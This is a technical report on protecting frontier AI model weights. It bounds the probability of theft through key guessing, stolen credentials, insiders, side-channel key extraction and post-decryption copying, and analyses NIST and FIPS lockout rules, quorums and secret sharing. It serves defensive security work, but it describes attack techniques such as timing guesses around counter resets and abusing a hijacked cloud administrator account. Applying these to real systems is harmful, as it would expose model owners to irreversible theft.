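# Bounding the attack resistance of access controls on frontier model weights

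## Weight-decryption keys, the people who can use them, and what a bound says

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. Anyone who has the weights, suitable computers and a description of the network's layout can run the model. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, therefore have good reason to encrypt the weights and control who can decrypt them. This involves controlling the decryption keys, the devices that store the keys, and the people and programs with permission to use those devices. A bound on the attack resistance of these controls is an upper limit on the probability that a given attacker gets through with a given number of tries and amount of time. This probability can be bounded very precisely for some parts of the system but hardly at all for others.

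Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to make it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND that draws on interviews with some thirty experts, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the stolen model, the thief needs computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and knowledge of the architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

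The owner also cannot reverse the theft. A company can cancel a stolen password or close an abusive account because every later use passes through the company's servers. Stolen weights run on the thief's machines, where the owner can no longer monitor, restrict or switch off the model, and any further copy works as well as the original. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the leading models of its day leaked irreversibly. The press reports behind that count concern a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Because a single theft is enough, the relevant probability is that of at least one theft over the whole period in which the weights are worth stealing.

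### Layered encryption

Frontier weights run to terabytes. A hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-protected device that stores keys and performs operations with them without revealing them, is a poor tool for decrypting files of that size. Developers can get round this with two layers of keys, an arrangement that cryptographers call envelope encryption. The reference design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, goes roughly as follows:

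1. The developer generates a data key and encrypts the weight files with it.
2. A second key, the key-encryption key, encrypts ("wraps") the data key. This second key stays inside a key management system, a service that typically keeps such keys in HSMs. The wrapped data key can sit in ordinary storage.
3. A server that is about to run the model fetches the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key, opens a secure connection to the key management system and authenticates itself. It does so by attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about what it is and what software it is running. The statement includes a fresh public key for this one exchange.
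4. The key management system checks the statement against its access policy, unwraps the data key, encrypts it again under the server's fresh public key and sends it back.
5. The server recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and loads them into its AI accelerators.

Both keys count as weight-decryption keys because using either one opens the files. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes an architecture with the same order of events, in which the model arrives encrypted and a key-release service checks evidence about the machine before anything becomes readable. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), Anthropic described its own version as early research and said it would rely for now on its computing providers for the data centre's physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines from one another.

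When keys are layered, decrypting the weights requires authorization in the key management system's policy rather than knowledge of the key, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. This is a gain because nobody has to handle the key-encryption key, but people can edit the policy. In an example from the two organizations, an attacker gains the ability to decrypt the weights without breaking the cipher or interfering with the HSM. The attacker takes over the developer's administrator account at a cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, finds which key protects them, and grants the account permission to decrypt.

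The operators of such a system are the people and programs that authenticate to the key-holding device. They include the servers that run the model and whoever administers the policy, and may include custodians, whose approval can help to release a key. RAND's interviewees also worried about "break glass" access, which is granted for emergencies or legal compliance. These permissions sometimes cover every relevant encryption key, and the staff who hold them may have little technical training.

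The location of the key management system also determines whom the developer has to trust. A cloud provider's own key service is convenient, but the provider then has technical access to it. A developer can avoid relying on the provider by running its own service, which is difficult to engineer. If the service runs inside the same protected environment as the model, the key never leaves that environment, though the engineering is no easier.

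No arrangement of keys closes the gap at step 5. In 2025, methods for computing on encrypted data were still far too slow for models of this size, so the weights have to be unencrypted somewhere whenever the model runs.

### Routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 ways to attack model weights, in nine categories. To bound the risk to encrypted weights, we can group most of them into five routes.

An attacker has no realistic chance of guessing the data key itself. RAND calls for 256-bit keys from the second of its five protection levels upward, and a key of that length has about 10^77 possible values. The credential that lets an operator use the key may be much easier to guess. RAND cites an analysis of leaked passwords in which the thousand most common ones accounted for 6 percent of the total and the ten million most common for 54 percent.

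A credential's length doesn't matter if an attacker can steal it. Attackers who broke into the password manager LastPass captured an employee's password by putting a keystroke logger on the employee's home computer. People also expose credentials through carelessness. By one count in RAND's report, 5.5 of every 1,000 code contributions on the software-hosting site GitHub contained an unprotected secret such as a password or key.

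Misusing legitimate access doesn't require guessing or stealing a key. An insider here is anyone with real permissions who abuses them, acts under coercion, or has lost control of their account to someone else. Recruiting an insider may be easier than it sounds. RAND points out that a foreign intelligence service can pose as a group whose aims the employee already shares, such as greater openness or slower AI progress.

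A fourth route is to extract the key from the hardware, either by physical attack or through a side channel, which leaks information through timing, power use or electromagnetic emission. Many experts think it infeasible to leak terabytes of weights through such a low-bandwidth channel, but a key is far smaller. RAND gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example of an output limit for a server holding weights. At that rate, one terabyte would take about 285 years to leak, while a 32-byte key would take less than a third of a second. RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside the room with $3,000 of equipment.

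Finally, an attacker can bypass the keys by copying the weights after decryption. In January 2024 researchers disclosed a flaw, LeftoverLocals, that let one program on a machine read what another had left in the graphics processor's memory, possibly including weights. An attacker also needs no keys to copy forgotten backups and training checkpoints that nobody encrypted.

All of this assumes that the encryption algorithms are secure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list a cryptanalytic breakthrough as a separate risk. An attacker can steal the encrypted files today, store them, and decrypt them whenever a method or a key becomes available.

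### Online and offline guessing

How well a secret resists guessing depends on who checks the guesses. In online guessing, the attacker submits each guess to a device or server, which can count failures and stop responding. Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards agency's 2025 guidelines on digital identity, a system must disable a credential after at most 100 consecutive failures unless different rules apply to that type of credential. An attacker with 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

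In offline guessing, the attacker privately tests guesses against data they hold, such as a stolen file of password hashes (scrambled values that let a system check a password without storing it), so no system counts the failures. At a billion guesses a second, which is plausible when the hash is fast to compute, the attacker can try all one million six-digit codes in a millisecond.

Longer secrets narrow the difference between online and offline guessing but don't remove it. A random password with 60 bits of entropy, which RAND gives as an example of a sensible minimum, has about 10^18 possible values. A hundred online guesses have roughly a 1 in 10^16 chance of finding it. Offline, a thousand machines each making a billion guesses a second would try every value in under two weeks.

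RAND's benchmark allows a decryption key derived from a password. If the password alone determines the key, anyone who copies the encrypted weights can test passwords against them offline, for years if necessary. If the key is random and stays in a hardware security module (HSM), the copied files reveal nothing about the operator's PIN, and the attacker has to enter each guess into the device. NIST recommends a similar protection for stored passwords. Besides a random salt and a deliberately slow hash, which only increase the computation that guessing takes, the system should mix in a secret key that it stores separately, preferably in protected hardware. Without that key, an attacker can't test guesses against stolen hashes.

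### What a bound says

A bound on an attack has this form:

Pr[success within N attempts and time T, for a stated attacker] ≤ ε

The number is meaningful only if all the terms are stated. Suppose a device holds a random six-digit PIN and erases its keys after ten wrong entries. An attacker who knows nothing about the PIN and can only type guesses has at most ten chances in a million, so ε is 10^-5 for N = 10, and T does not matter because the device never allows an eleventh guess. If a device slows guesses down but never erases its keys, T matters a great deal because more time allows more guesses. For that reason, FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, has stated guessing limits both per attempt and per minute. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key management system offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights, which reduces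 the time available for an attack.

The bound ε depends on the assumptions built into the stated attacker, and these can be false. Let δ be the probability that at least one of them is false, for example because the PIN was somebody's birthday or because a firmware flaw lets an attacker reset the counter. Then the chance of success is at most ε + δ. For the PIN above, a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a flaw is a hundred times the chance of guessing the PIN. Published figures for ε usually leave out δ, which is often the larger of the two.

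Combining routes takes one more inequality, the union bound. If p₁ to p₅ are upper limits on the probabilities of success by the five routes over the same period, then

Pr[at least one route succeeds] ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅

The routes need not be statistically independent, which matters because a capable state would probably try several at once and use what it learned on one to help with another. An attack that belongs to two routes, such as using a stolen password to edit a policy, is counted twice, which makes the limit looser but still valid. The limit is wrong if the sum leaves out a route, and RAND assumes that some attack methods are still unknown to security experts. The sum therefore needs an extra term for those methods, and nobody knows its value.

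Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly probabilities are one in a billion for guessing, 1 percent for a stolen credential, 2 percent for misuse by an insider, 0.1 percent for key extraction and 1 percent for copying from memory. The probability that at least one of these attacks succeeds is then at most 4.1 percent, the sum, and at least 2 percent, the largest single probability. Lengthening the PIN until guessing falls to one in a quadrillion leaves the upper bound at 4.1 percent, because a longer PIN does not reduce the other four risks, such as misuse by a bribed administrator. RAND likewise concludes that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another.

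The union bound adds probabilities rather than multiplying them. Multiplying is correct only when an attacker must pass every barrier in turn and the barriers fail independently. If two barriers each fail once in a thousand cases, both fail once in a million only if their failures are independent. A single administrator with rights over both would break that independence.

Few kinds of evidence can supply the numbers. Mathematical proofs can, for guessing and for rules that require several approvals, given their assumptions. Laboratory experiments also yield figures, but narrow ones, such as how many measurements a particular attack needed to recover a key from a particular chip, and a better attack may need fewer. A deployed system's attempt limit can fix N if it works as its designers describe. Certification mostly provides a ranking, because a pass means that a laboratory has checked a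 product against a list of requirements, which doesn't establish a probability of compromise. Expert judgement also provides rankings. RAND's feasibility scores, on a scale of one to five, roughly represent the likelihood that a single operation succeeds, usually against an average technology company with basic defences. RAND calls them a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not true averages. Many operations together would have a higher chance of success than the score suggests. Incident reports can prove that a route is open, but calculating a rate would require counting failed attempts and unnoticed thefts, and many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

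## The mathematics of guessing: one attempt, one minute, one year

Before a hardware security module uses a weight-decryption key, it checks that the request comes from an authorized operator. An attacker without a credential can try to guess one. The chance of success depends on how predictable the credential is and how many guesses the module accepts, and a designer can control both. The traditional limits on guessing cover a single attempt and one minute of attempts, but an attacker seeking a frontier model's weights can keep trying for a year.

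### The limits in FIPS 140-2

FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the US standard for cryptographic modules, set two limits for modules that authenticate their operators. A single random attempt had to have less than a one in 1,000,000 chance of success, and all the attempts within any one minute had to have a combined chance of less than one in 100,000. Both limits covered false acceptances as well as lucky guesses, so they also applied to fingerprint readers, which sometimes accept the wrong finger.

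If a secret has S equally likely values and the module accepts r different guesses a minute, the limits amount to

1/S < 10⁻⁶ and r/S < 10⁻⁵

A random six-digit PIN has exactly a million values, so it just misses the first limit. A random seven-digit PIN meets it, and the module can then accept up to 99 guesses a minute. The near miss makes no difference in practice, so a secret with a million values, guessed ten times a minute, is a convenient model of a module that barely complies.

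FIPS 140-2 also prohibited feedback that would weaken the authentication. If a module's error messages or response time revealed whether each digit of a PIN was correct, an attacker could work out a six-digit PIN one digit at a time, in at most 60 guesses instead of a million.

### How FIPS 140-3 treats the same requirement

The current standard is FIPS 140-3, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), which aligns US certification with the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. The last active FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to a historical list on September 21, 2026, according to *FIPS 140-3*, a guide from the security company Keyfactor.

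The two numbers are less prominent under the new standard. *CMVP Approved Authentication Mechanisms* (Schaffer, 2020), NIST's document on how operators may authenticate to a module, gives no numerical limit. It lists the types of credential that each FIPS Level allows and points manufacturers to NIST's digital identity guidelines as a framework. If manufacturers can't meet a requirement in the guidelines, they should justify the exception. Under NIST's *CMVP Security Policy Requirements* (2023), manufacturers must also explain in the module's security policy, a public document that accompanies the certificate, how the module meets the requirement for strength of authentication.

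The underlying texts change at different speeds. In 2023 NIST was still using the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790, with corrections from 2015. A third edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), has since come out. In August 2021 NIST issued guidance on how its identity guidelines apply to cryptographic modules, and the change log in its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* lists no revision of that guidance up to September 2025.

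At least one major manufacturer still calculates against the old limits. Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module* (2024) is the security policy of a module certified at FIPS Level 3. Administrators and client applications log in to it with a private key rather than a password. The calculation for them has three steps:

1. The smallest key that the module accepts gives a security strength of 128 bits, so a random attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. This is less than one in 1,000,000.
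2. The module can process around 2²⁰ commands a minute, which is about a million.
3. The chance of success within one minute is therefore 2²⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻¹⁰⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³³. This is less than one in 100,000.

Entrust's calculation stops at one minute of guessing. A year has 525,600 minutes, or about 2¹⁹, so a year of guessing at full speed succeeds with a probability of about 2⁻⁸⁹, or roughly 2 in 10²⁷. This probability is so low that the module doesn't need to count failed logins.

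However, the figure of 2⁻¹²⁸ is a convention. A security strength of 128 bits means the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ operations, and an attacker who has the operator's public key can perform those operations offline. At 10¹⁸ operations a second, this would take about ten trillion years. That estimate assumes nobody has a much faster method, but a sufficiently large quantum computer would provide one for the elliptic-curve keys this module uses.

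The calculation also assumes that the operator's key is secret, which isn't true of a new module. Entrust sets the keys for its administration service to a default value, and the customer must change them before initializing the module. Until then, anyone who knows the default can authenticate on the first attempt.

Entrust makes a similar calculation for the module's security officers, who log in with smartcards. To forge the data on a card, an attacker would have to guess a 256-bit authentication code, and the probability of doing so within one minute is 2⁻²³⁶. This figure doesn't cover theft, because an attacker with a stolen card doesn't have to guess the code.

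### From one minute to one year

The FIPS 140-2 limits also allow much weaker secrets than Entrust's. A module that barely complies could have a fixed secret with a million equally likely values. An attacker who makes ten guesses a minute without repeating any would try 14,400 values in a day, for a 1.44 percent chance of success. The chance rises to 10.1 percent after a week and 100 percent after 69.4 days, when the attacker has tried every value.

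A longer secret doesn't necessarily take longer to guess, because the per-minute limit lets the module accept guesses faster as the number of possible values grows. With an eight-digit PIN, the module can accept nearly 1,000 guesses a minute. In general, if r/S is 10⁻⁵, a full search takes S/r = 100,000 minutes, which is again 69.4 days. The per-minute limit therefore guarantees only that a full search takes more than 69.4 days, and on average the attacker finds the secret halfway through. The weights of a frontier model can be worth stealing for much longer than 69.4 days.

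Now suppose that the module replaces the secret with a new random value every minute. Earlier failures no longer help the attacker, because a value that was wrong a minute ago may be right now. The attacker fails in any given minute with probability 1 − 10⁻⁵, and so the chance of at least one success in m minutes is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^m

This comes to 9.6 percent after a week, 63 percent after 69.4 days and 99.5 percent after a year. Changing the secret delays the attacker a little and means success is never certain, but it doesn't protect against a year of guessing. One-time codes work roughly this way. NIST requires clock-based codes to change at least every two minutes, and requires a limit on failed attempts when the codes are short.

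The union bound leads to the same conclusion more crudely. Adding up a probability of 10⁻⁵ for each of the 525,600 minutes in a year gives 5.3. Since no probability exceeds 1, a limit of one in 100,000 per minute places no useful bound on the probability for the whole year.

A module that has to remain usable needs a cap on the total number of failures, because slowing the guesses down further is inefficient. If the module waits 30 seconds after every failure, an attacker gets two guesses a minute and can try all one million values in 347 days. To keep the yearly chance of a correct guess at one in 10,000 through delays alone, the module could accept only 100 guesses a year, or about one every three and a half days. An operator who mistyped a code would have to wait that long to try again.

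### A cap on failed attempts

If an attacker is limited to N guesses, the chance of finding a secret chosen at random from S possibilities is at most N/S, however long the attacker waits. NIST's general cap is 100 consecutive failures, after which the owner must register the credential again before using it. NIST explains the number as a compromise between the trouble of recovering a locked account and the chance that an attacker guesses correctly within 100 attempts, which is 10⁻⁴ for a random six-digit code.

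This cap applies to each account, so an attacker who can target several operators gets 100 guesses at each operator's code. If 50 operators can use a weight-decryption key and each has a random six-digit code, the chance of finding at least one code is at most 50 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.5 percent. With 10,000 accounts, it would be 63 percent. Reducing the number of people who can unlock a key therefore lowers the risk from both guessing and insiders.

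Account recovery can also undermine the cap. If the help desk issues a new code whenever an account locks, the attacker gets another 100 guesses each time. NIST closes one version of this loophole by requiring that systems that send codes to a phone or other separate device not reset the failure count when they generate a new code. Without that rule, an attacker could request a new code after every 99 failures and never reach the cap.

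A strict cap on wrong guesses lets anyone who can submit codes lock out the real operators. If servers need an operator's approval to load a model, locking out every operator might take the service down. Developers can reduce this risk by restricting who can reach the login page, which also reduces the number of guesses.

NIST sets a lower cap on failed attempts for PINs that unlock a physical credential, such as a smartcard or security key. After at most ten consecutive failures, the device must stop working and its owner must use a different one. NIST requires these PINs to have at least four characters and recommends six. Ten guesses have a one in 1,000 chance of finding a random four-digit PIN and a one in 100,000 chance of finding a random six-digit one. Some key vaults go further and erase the secret after too many failures.

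The arithmetic is less reliable for biometrics. NIST requires a fingerprint or face reader to accept a random stranger at most once in 10,000 comparisons, and it allows no more than 50 consecutive failures, or 100 if the reader can detect fakes. By the union bound, a stranger has at most a 0.5 percent chance of getting in within 50 attempts, or 1 percent within 100. These limits apply only to someone who presents their own finger or face. For imitations, NIST recommends that testing show an acceptance rate below 7 percent, which could be hundreds of times higher than the rate for strangers. NIST allows biometrics only in combination with a physical credential.

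Long random secrets don't need a cap on failed attempts. NIST requires limits on failed attempts for one-time codes shorter than 64 bits but only recommends them for longer ones. At 2²⁰ guesses a minute, the speed Entrust gives for its module, an attacker could try about 2³⁹ values in a year. The probability of guessing a random 64-bit secret in that time is 2⁻²⁵, or about one in 34 million.

### Counters that reset

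NIST's cap counts consecutive failures. The system should reset the count after a genuine login, because otherwise an operator who mistypes a code once a week would eventually get locked out. An attacker can exploit the reset by stopping just short of the cap and waiting for the operator to log in.

Suppose an operator with a random six-digit code logs in once a day, and an attacker makes 99 guesses between logins without repeating any. The account never locks. Over a year the attacker makes 99 × 365 = 36,135 guesses, which gives a 3.6 percent chance of success, about 360 times the chance the cap appeared to allow. If the operator logs in ten times a day and the attacker can keep pace, the chance rises to 36 percent.

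The attacker needs some knowledge of the operator's login habits, because too many guesses before the next login will lock the account. Holidays and sick days make the timing harder. A cautious attacker can make 50 guesses a day instead of 99 and still have a 1.8 percent chance of success over a year. The attack also produces tens of thousands of failed logins, so it should be easy to notice if anyone looks at the total rather than the current count.

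A second counter, which genuine logins don't reset, restores a firm bound. If a system replaces a six-digit code after 1,000 failures in total, an attacker has at most a 0.1 percent chance of finding that code, however often the operator logs in. The chances below are for one year of guessing, with a separate random six-digit code for each operator.

| Rule | One operator | At least one of 50 operators |
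|---|---|---|
| Ten guesses a minute, no cap | Certain after 69.4 days | Certain |
| Cap of 100 consecutive failures, no genuine logins | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Cap of 100 consecutive failures, one genuine login a day | 3.6% | 84% |
| Cap of 10 consecutive failures, no genuine logins | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| Cap of 10 consecutive failures, one genuine login a day | 0.33% | 15% |
| Cap of 1,000 failures in total, after which the account stays locked | 0.1% | 4.9% |

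Resets matter less for a PIN on a physical credential. Someone who steals the device has at most ten guesses, because the owner no longer has it to reset the counter. Malicious software on the owner's computer could guess between legitimate uses, but it could more easily record the PIN as the owner types it.

### Secrets that people choose

The calculations so far assume that every value of the secret is equally likely. People choose some PINs and passwords more often than others, and a sensible attacker tries the most popular ones first. The FIPS 140-2 limits apply to a *random* attempt, so a seven-digit PIN formally satisfies them even if half the operators choose 1234567.

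To measure the risk, rank the possible secrets from most to least likely and call their probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. An attacker who knows the ranking and makes the best N guesses succeeds with probability

λ(N) = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N

The min-entropy of the secret is a measure of its strength based only on the likeliest value:

H = −log₂ p₁

No value is more likely than the attacker's first guess, so λ(N) is at most N × 2^(−H). For a random secret with S possible values, H is log₂ S and the bound is again N/S. A random six-digit PIN has a min-entropy of 19.9 bits. If one operator in a hundred chose 123456, the min-entropy of the operators' PINs would be at most 6.6 bits, and an attacker's first guess would have at least a 1 percent chance of success. Against a random PIN, 100 guesses have a 0.01 percent chance.

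The more familiar measure, Shannon entropy, averages over all the values and can be badly misleading here. If half of all operators choose 000000 and the other half pick a six-digit PIN at random, the Shannon entropy is about 11 bits, which suggests roughly one chance in 2,000 per guess. But the min-entropy is 1 bit, and the first guess succeeds half the time.

Leaked passwords show how far real choices are from random. In the analysis that RAND cites, the thousand most common passwords accounted for 6 percent of the total. That is an average of 0.006 percent each, and the most common one had at least that share, so the min-entropy is at most about 14 bits, however long the passwords were. The hundred most common must account for at least a tenth of the 6 percent, so an attacker with 100 guesses would have at least a 0.6 percent chance against a password from this population, compared with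 0.01 percent against a random six-digit code.

Trying the same popular passwords on many accounts improves the attacker's odds further. If 50 operators chose their passwords independently from this population, an attacker who made 100 guesses at each account would have a 26 percent or greater chance of opening at least one. If the counter resets daily, the attacker could try all thousand popular passwords on each account within eleven days.

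These passwords come from leaked accounts, and the administrators of an AI company's key management system may well choose better ones. The figures also don't transfer to PINs, which have far fewer possible values and their own popular patterns. But the figures do show that the length of a secret can't support a bound when people choose the secret themselves.

Min-entropy also depends on what the attacker knows. A century has 36,525 dates, so if an operator uses their date of birth as a six-digit PIN, its min-entropy is at most about 15 bits for an attacker who knows only that it is a date. A colleague who knows the operator's date of birth needs one guess. For an insider, the ranking of likely secrets may be very different from the one in a published list.

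NIST's main remedy is a blocklist. Systems must reject new passwords that appear on a list of common, expected or compromised ones, and the list should be long enough that an attacker reaches the cap on failures before trying any password the system permits. For PINs on physical credentials, NIST recommends a blocklist but doesn't require one. A blocklist removes the most probable values, but the people who would have chosen them choose something else, perhaps a small variation, so nobody can calculate the new p₁ from the blocklist alone. NIST requires systems to offer guidance on choosing a strong password, partly to discourage such variations.

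NIST also prohibits the traditional requirements that passwords mix character types and be changed on a schedule, although systems must force a change when there is evidence of a compromise. It relies on length instead, requiring at least 15 characters if the password is the only credential, or eight if the operator also uses a second one.

A developer that wants a number it can defend can take the simpler option of assigning secrets at random, which NIST permits. Eight random lower-case letters have about 2 × 10¹¹ possible values, so 100 guesses have around a one in two billion chance of success. Operators may find such passwords harder to remember, and some will write them down, which increases the risk of theft.

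### Keys held in hardware

Operators can avoid memorized secrets almost entirely by using a private key inside a smartcard, security key or similar device. At login, the system sends the device a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the system checks the signature with the matching public key. The private key never has to leave the device, and NIST requires the key to provide a security strength of at least 112 bits. Even at 2²⁰ attempts a minute for a year, the chance of guessing it is about 2⁻⁷³, or one in 10²².

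The challenge can be a weaker point than the key. NIST allows challenges of 64 bits. Suppose an attacker has recorded 1,000 valid responses and keeps requesting new challenges, hoping for a repeat of one already answered. If the system draws its challenges at random, each request has a 1,000 in 2⁶⁴ chance of a repeat. At 2²⁰ requests a minute, the chance over a year is about 3 in 100,000, far higher than the chance of guessing the key. Longer challenges make the risk negligible, as does a protocol in which the signature also covers details of the particular connection.

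Such signatures also protect against phishing. An attacker can trick an operator into typing a password or one-time code into a fake login page, then pass it to the real system within seconds. A device with a phishing-resistant credential ties its signature to the name of the real system or to one specific connection, so a signature obtained through a fake page does not work elsewhere.

For the highest of NIST's three assurance levels, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton et al., 2025) requires a phishing-resistant credential whose key cannot be exported, and a second factor such as a PIN. An attacker must then steal the device or use it where it is. Some other credentials let their owners copy the key to other devices through a cloud service, so an attacker who breaks into that service may be able to copy the key too.

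The PIN still provides some protection after a theft. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that a thief takes an operator's device. With a random six-digit PIN and ten tries, the yearly chance that a thief takes the device and guesses the PIN is 1 percent of 10⁻⁵, or one in ten million. But stealing the device and learning the PIN may not be independent. If the thief has watched the operator type the PIN, the yearly chance is close to the full 1 percent.

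An attacker who controls the operator's computer may not need to steal anything, because software on the computer can get a challenge signed by the device while it is plugged in and unlocked. NIST's countermeasure is to require a deliberate action for each login, such as pressing a button on the device. This makes it harder to use the device without the operator noticing, but the operator may press the button for a malicious request that looks ordinary. When a program logs in to a module, no one is there to press a button. On Entrust's module, a client application authenticates with its own private key, so an attacker who takes over the application can make requests without learning the key.

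None of this stops an operator who cooperates with the attacker, either. Temoshok and colleagues state that NIST's assurance levels protect against credential theft but not against people who willingly share their credentials, and that very few technical controls can detect or prevent such collusion.

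## The mathematics of shared control: requiring several people to release a key

If several people must approve each release of a weight-decryption key, one corrupt or careless operator can't release it alone. The SL5 Standard for model weights includes dual authorization, and some AI developers report two-party controls. More generally, a k-of-n quorum requires approval from any k of the n custodians. Its strength depends on how the system enforces it and on whether a single cause could make several custodians fail.

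### Approval software and hardware quorums

The simplest way to enforce the rule is an approval workflow in software. One custodian files a request, another approves it, and a program with permission to use the key then calls the key management system. The HSM receives one valid request from one authorized program and has no record of the approvals. An administrator who can edit the workflow's rules, or an attacker who steals the program's credential, can therefore release the key without any custodian's approval.

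An HSM can instead enforce the quorum itself. Entrust's *Access Control* describes a scheme in which the customer creates N administrator smartcards when setting up a group of modules, and the modules require K of those cards to authorize certain actions. Thales, another HSM manufacturer, describes a similar option in *Multifactor Quorum Authentication*, which splits a role's authentication secret across several physical keys. An attacker who takes over the approval software still needs the cards. But the module counts cards rather than people, so a thief who finds K cards in one safe meets the quorum alone.

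A hardware quorum may also cover fewer actions than its owner assumes. Entrust's administrator cards authorize configuration changes, recovery and replacement. AWS's *Using quorum authentication for crypto officers* describes a minimum number of approvals that customers set for managing the HSM's users. Neither rule by itself requires an application to collect several approvals before decrypting data.

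Some settings trade some protection for convenience. With auto-activation, Thales modules keep the quorum's secrets for two hours after losing power, so they can return to service after a reboot without the custodians. Entrust's *Configuring Allowed Smart Cards for an nShield HSM* recommends leaving an operator card in the module's slot, because modules in one certified mode need a card for most operations. This single card is separate from the administrators' quorum, but if it never leaves the slot, it doesn't show that an operator is present.

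### Splitting the key

Even with a hardware quorum, the complete key is stored in one device. Secret sharing divides the key into n pieces, called shares, so that any k of them can reconstruct the key and any k − 1 reveal nothing about it.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, every group of five needs its own lock that none of them can open but each of the other six scientists can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

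Shamir replaced the locks with a polynomial. For a two-of-three rule, the polynomial is a straight line. Take a secret of 11 and do all the arithmetic modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17:

1. Choose a random slope, say 5. The line is f(x) = 11 + 5x, and the secret is f(0).
2. Give the custodians f(1) = 16, f(2) = 21 = 4 and f(3) = 26 = 9.
3. To recover the secret, the first and third custodians calculate the slope: (9 − 16)/(3 − 1) = −7/2 = 10/2 = 5. They then step back from x = 1 to x = 0 and get 16 − 5 = 11.

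The first custodian knows only that the line passes through 16 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would fit with a slope of 16, and a secret of 7 would fit with a slope of 9. Each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so the share gives no information about the secret. For a k-of-n rule, the line becomes a polynomial of degree k − 1. A 256-bit key needs a prime larger than 2²⁵⁶ in place of 17.

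This guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's computing power, because k − 1 shares don't contain enough information to recover the key. But it covers only the shares. Whoever splits an existing key has the whole key beforehand, and somebody has to reassemble it to use it. In Shamir's example of a company that signs cheques, a device reads three executives' cards, builds a temporary copy of the signing key and later destroys it. Malicious software on that device could copy the key while it exists.

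### Threshold decryption

Threshold decryption avoids rebuilding the key. Each share-holding device does part of the calculation, and combining the partial results gives the decrypted message.

NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (2019) explains the idea with RSA signatures, and RSA decryption uses the same operation. In a toy version with modulus 33, the public exponent is 3 and the private exponent is 7. Encrypting the message 2 gives 2³ = 8. A dealer splits the private exponent into 9, 15 and 3, which add up to 27, or 7 modulo 20 (the modulus that applies to exponents here). The three devices calculate

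8⁹ = 29, 8¹⁵ = 32 and 8³ = 17 (modulo 33)

Multiplying these gives 29 × 32 × 17 ≡ 2 (mod 33), which is the original message. No device held the exponent 7 during decryption. This version needs all three devices. Schemes that let any k of n devices decrypt need more elaborate arithmetic.

The dealer in this example still knows the private key. Devices can avoid this by generating the shares jointly, so the complete key never exists anywhere. NIST has not yet standardized such schemes. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites proposals for threshold versions of RSA, AES and newer quantum-resistant algorithms, among others. NIST scheduled 24 preview talks on planned proposals between September 30 and October 13, 2026.

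For model weights, the devices would hold shares of the key-encryption key and use them to decrypt the data key, which an attacker on the server could still copy. An attacker may also be able to get the devices to decrypt the data key without stealing any shares. Brandão and Peralta allow designers to assume a malicious go-between that can authorize requests. Under this assumption, an attacker could obtain the data key with one request and decrypt the weights, even if the key-encryption key stays secret. Each device therefore needs its own way to check that a custodian approved the request.

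### The chance of a corrupt quorum

Let q be the probability that an attacker compromises a given custodian within a year, whether through bribery, blackmail or stolen credentials. If the custodians' fates are independent, the chance that the attacker gets at least k of n is

P(k, n) = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j custodians from n. The examples here use q = 1 percent, which is purely illustrative.

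With ten custodians, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. The chance that exactly one is corrupt is 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or 9.1 percent. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves a 0.43 percent chance that two or more are corrupt. The same method gives 0.011 percent for three or more. On these assumptions, requiring a second approver reduces the risk by a factor of about 22, and requiring a third reduces it by a further factor of 37.

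Developers may want more custodians so that someone is always available, but this raises the risk of a corrupt quorum if k stays the same. When k is two, going from ten custodians to 20 increases the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190, which raises the yearly chance of a corrupt pair from 0.43 to 1.7 percent. Raising k and n together can improve both security and availability. Suppose each custodian is independently unreachable a fifth of the time. A two-of-five rule leaves the developer short of approvers 0.7 percent of the time and has a 0.098 percent yearly chance of a corrupt quorum. A three-of-ten rule lowers these figures to 0.008 percent and 0.011 percent.

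The risk also grows with time, because stolen shares accumulate. If the shares stay the same for five years, the chance of losing any given share is 4.9 percent, and the chance of losing at least two of ten is 8.3 percent. A single custodian holding the whole key would be safer, at 4.9 percent. NIST warns that splitting a key gives attackers more targets, so with a low threshold and enough time, a split key can be less secure than an unsplit one. With a two-of-ten rule, the split key becomes less secure once the chance of losing each share exceeds about 2.5 percent.

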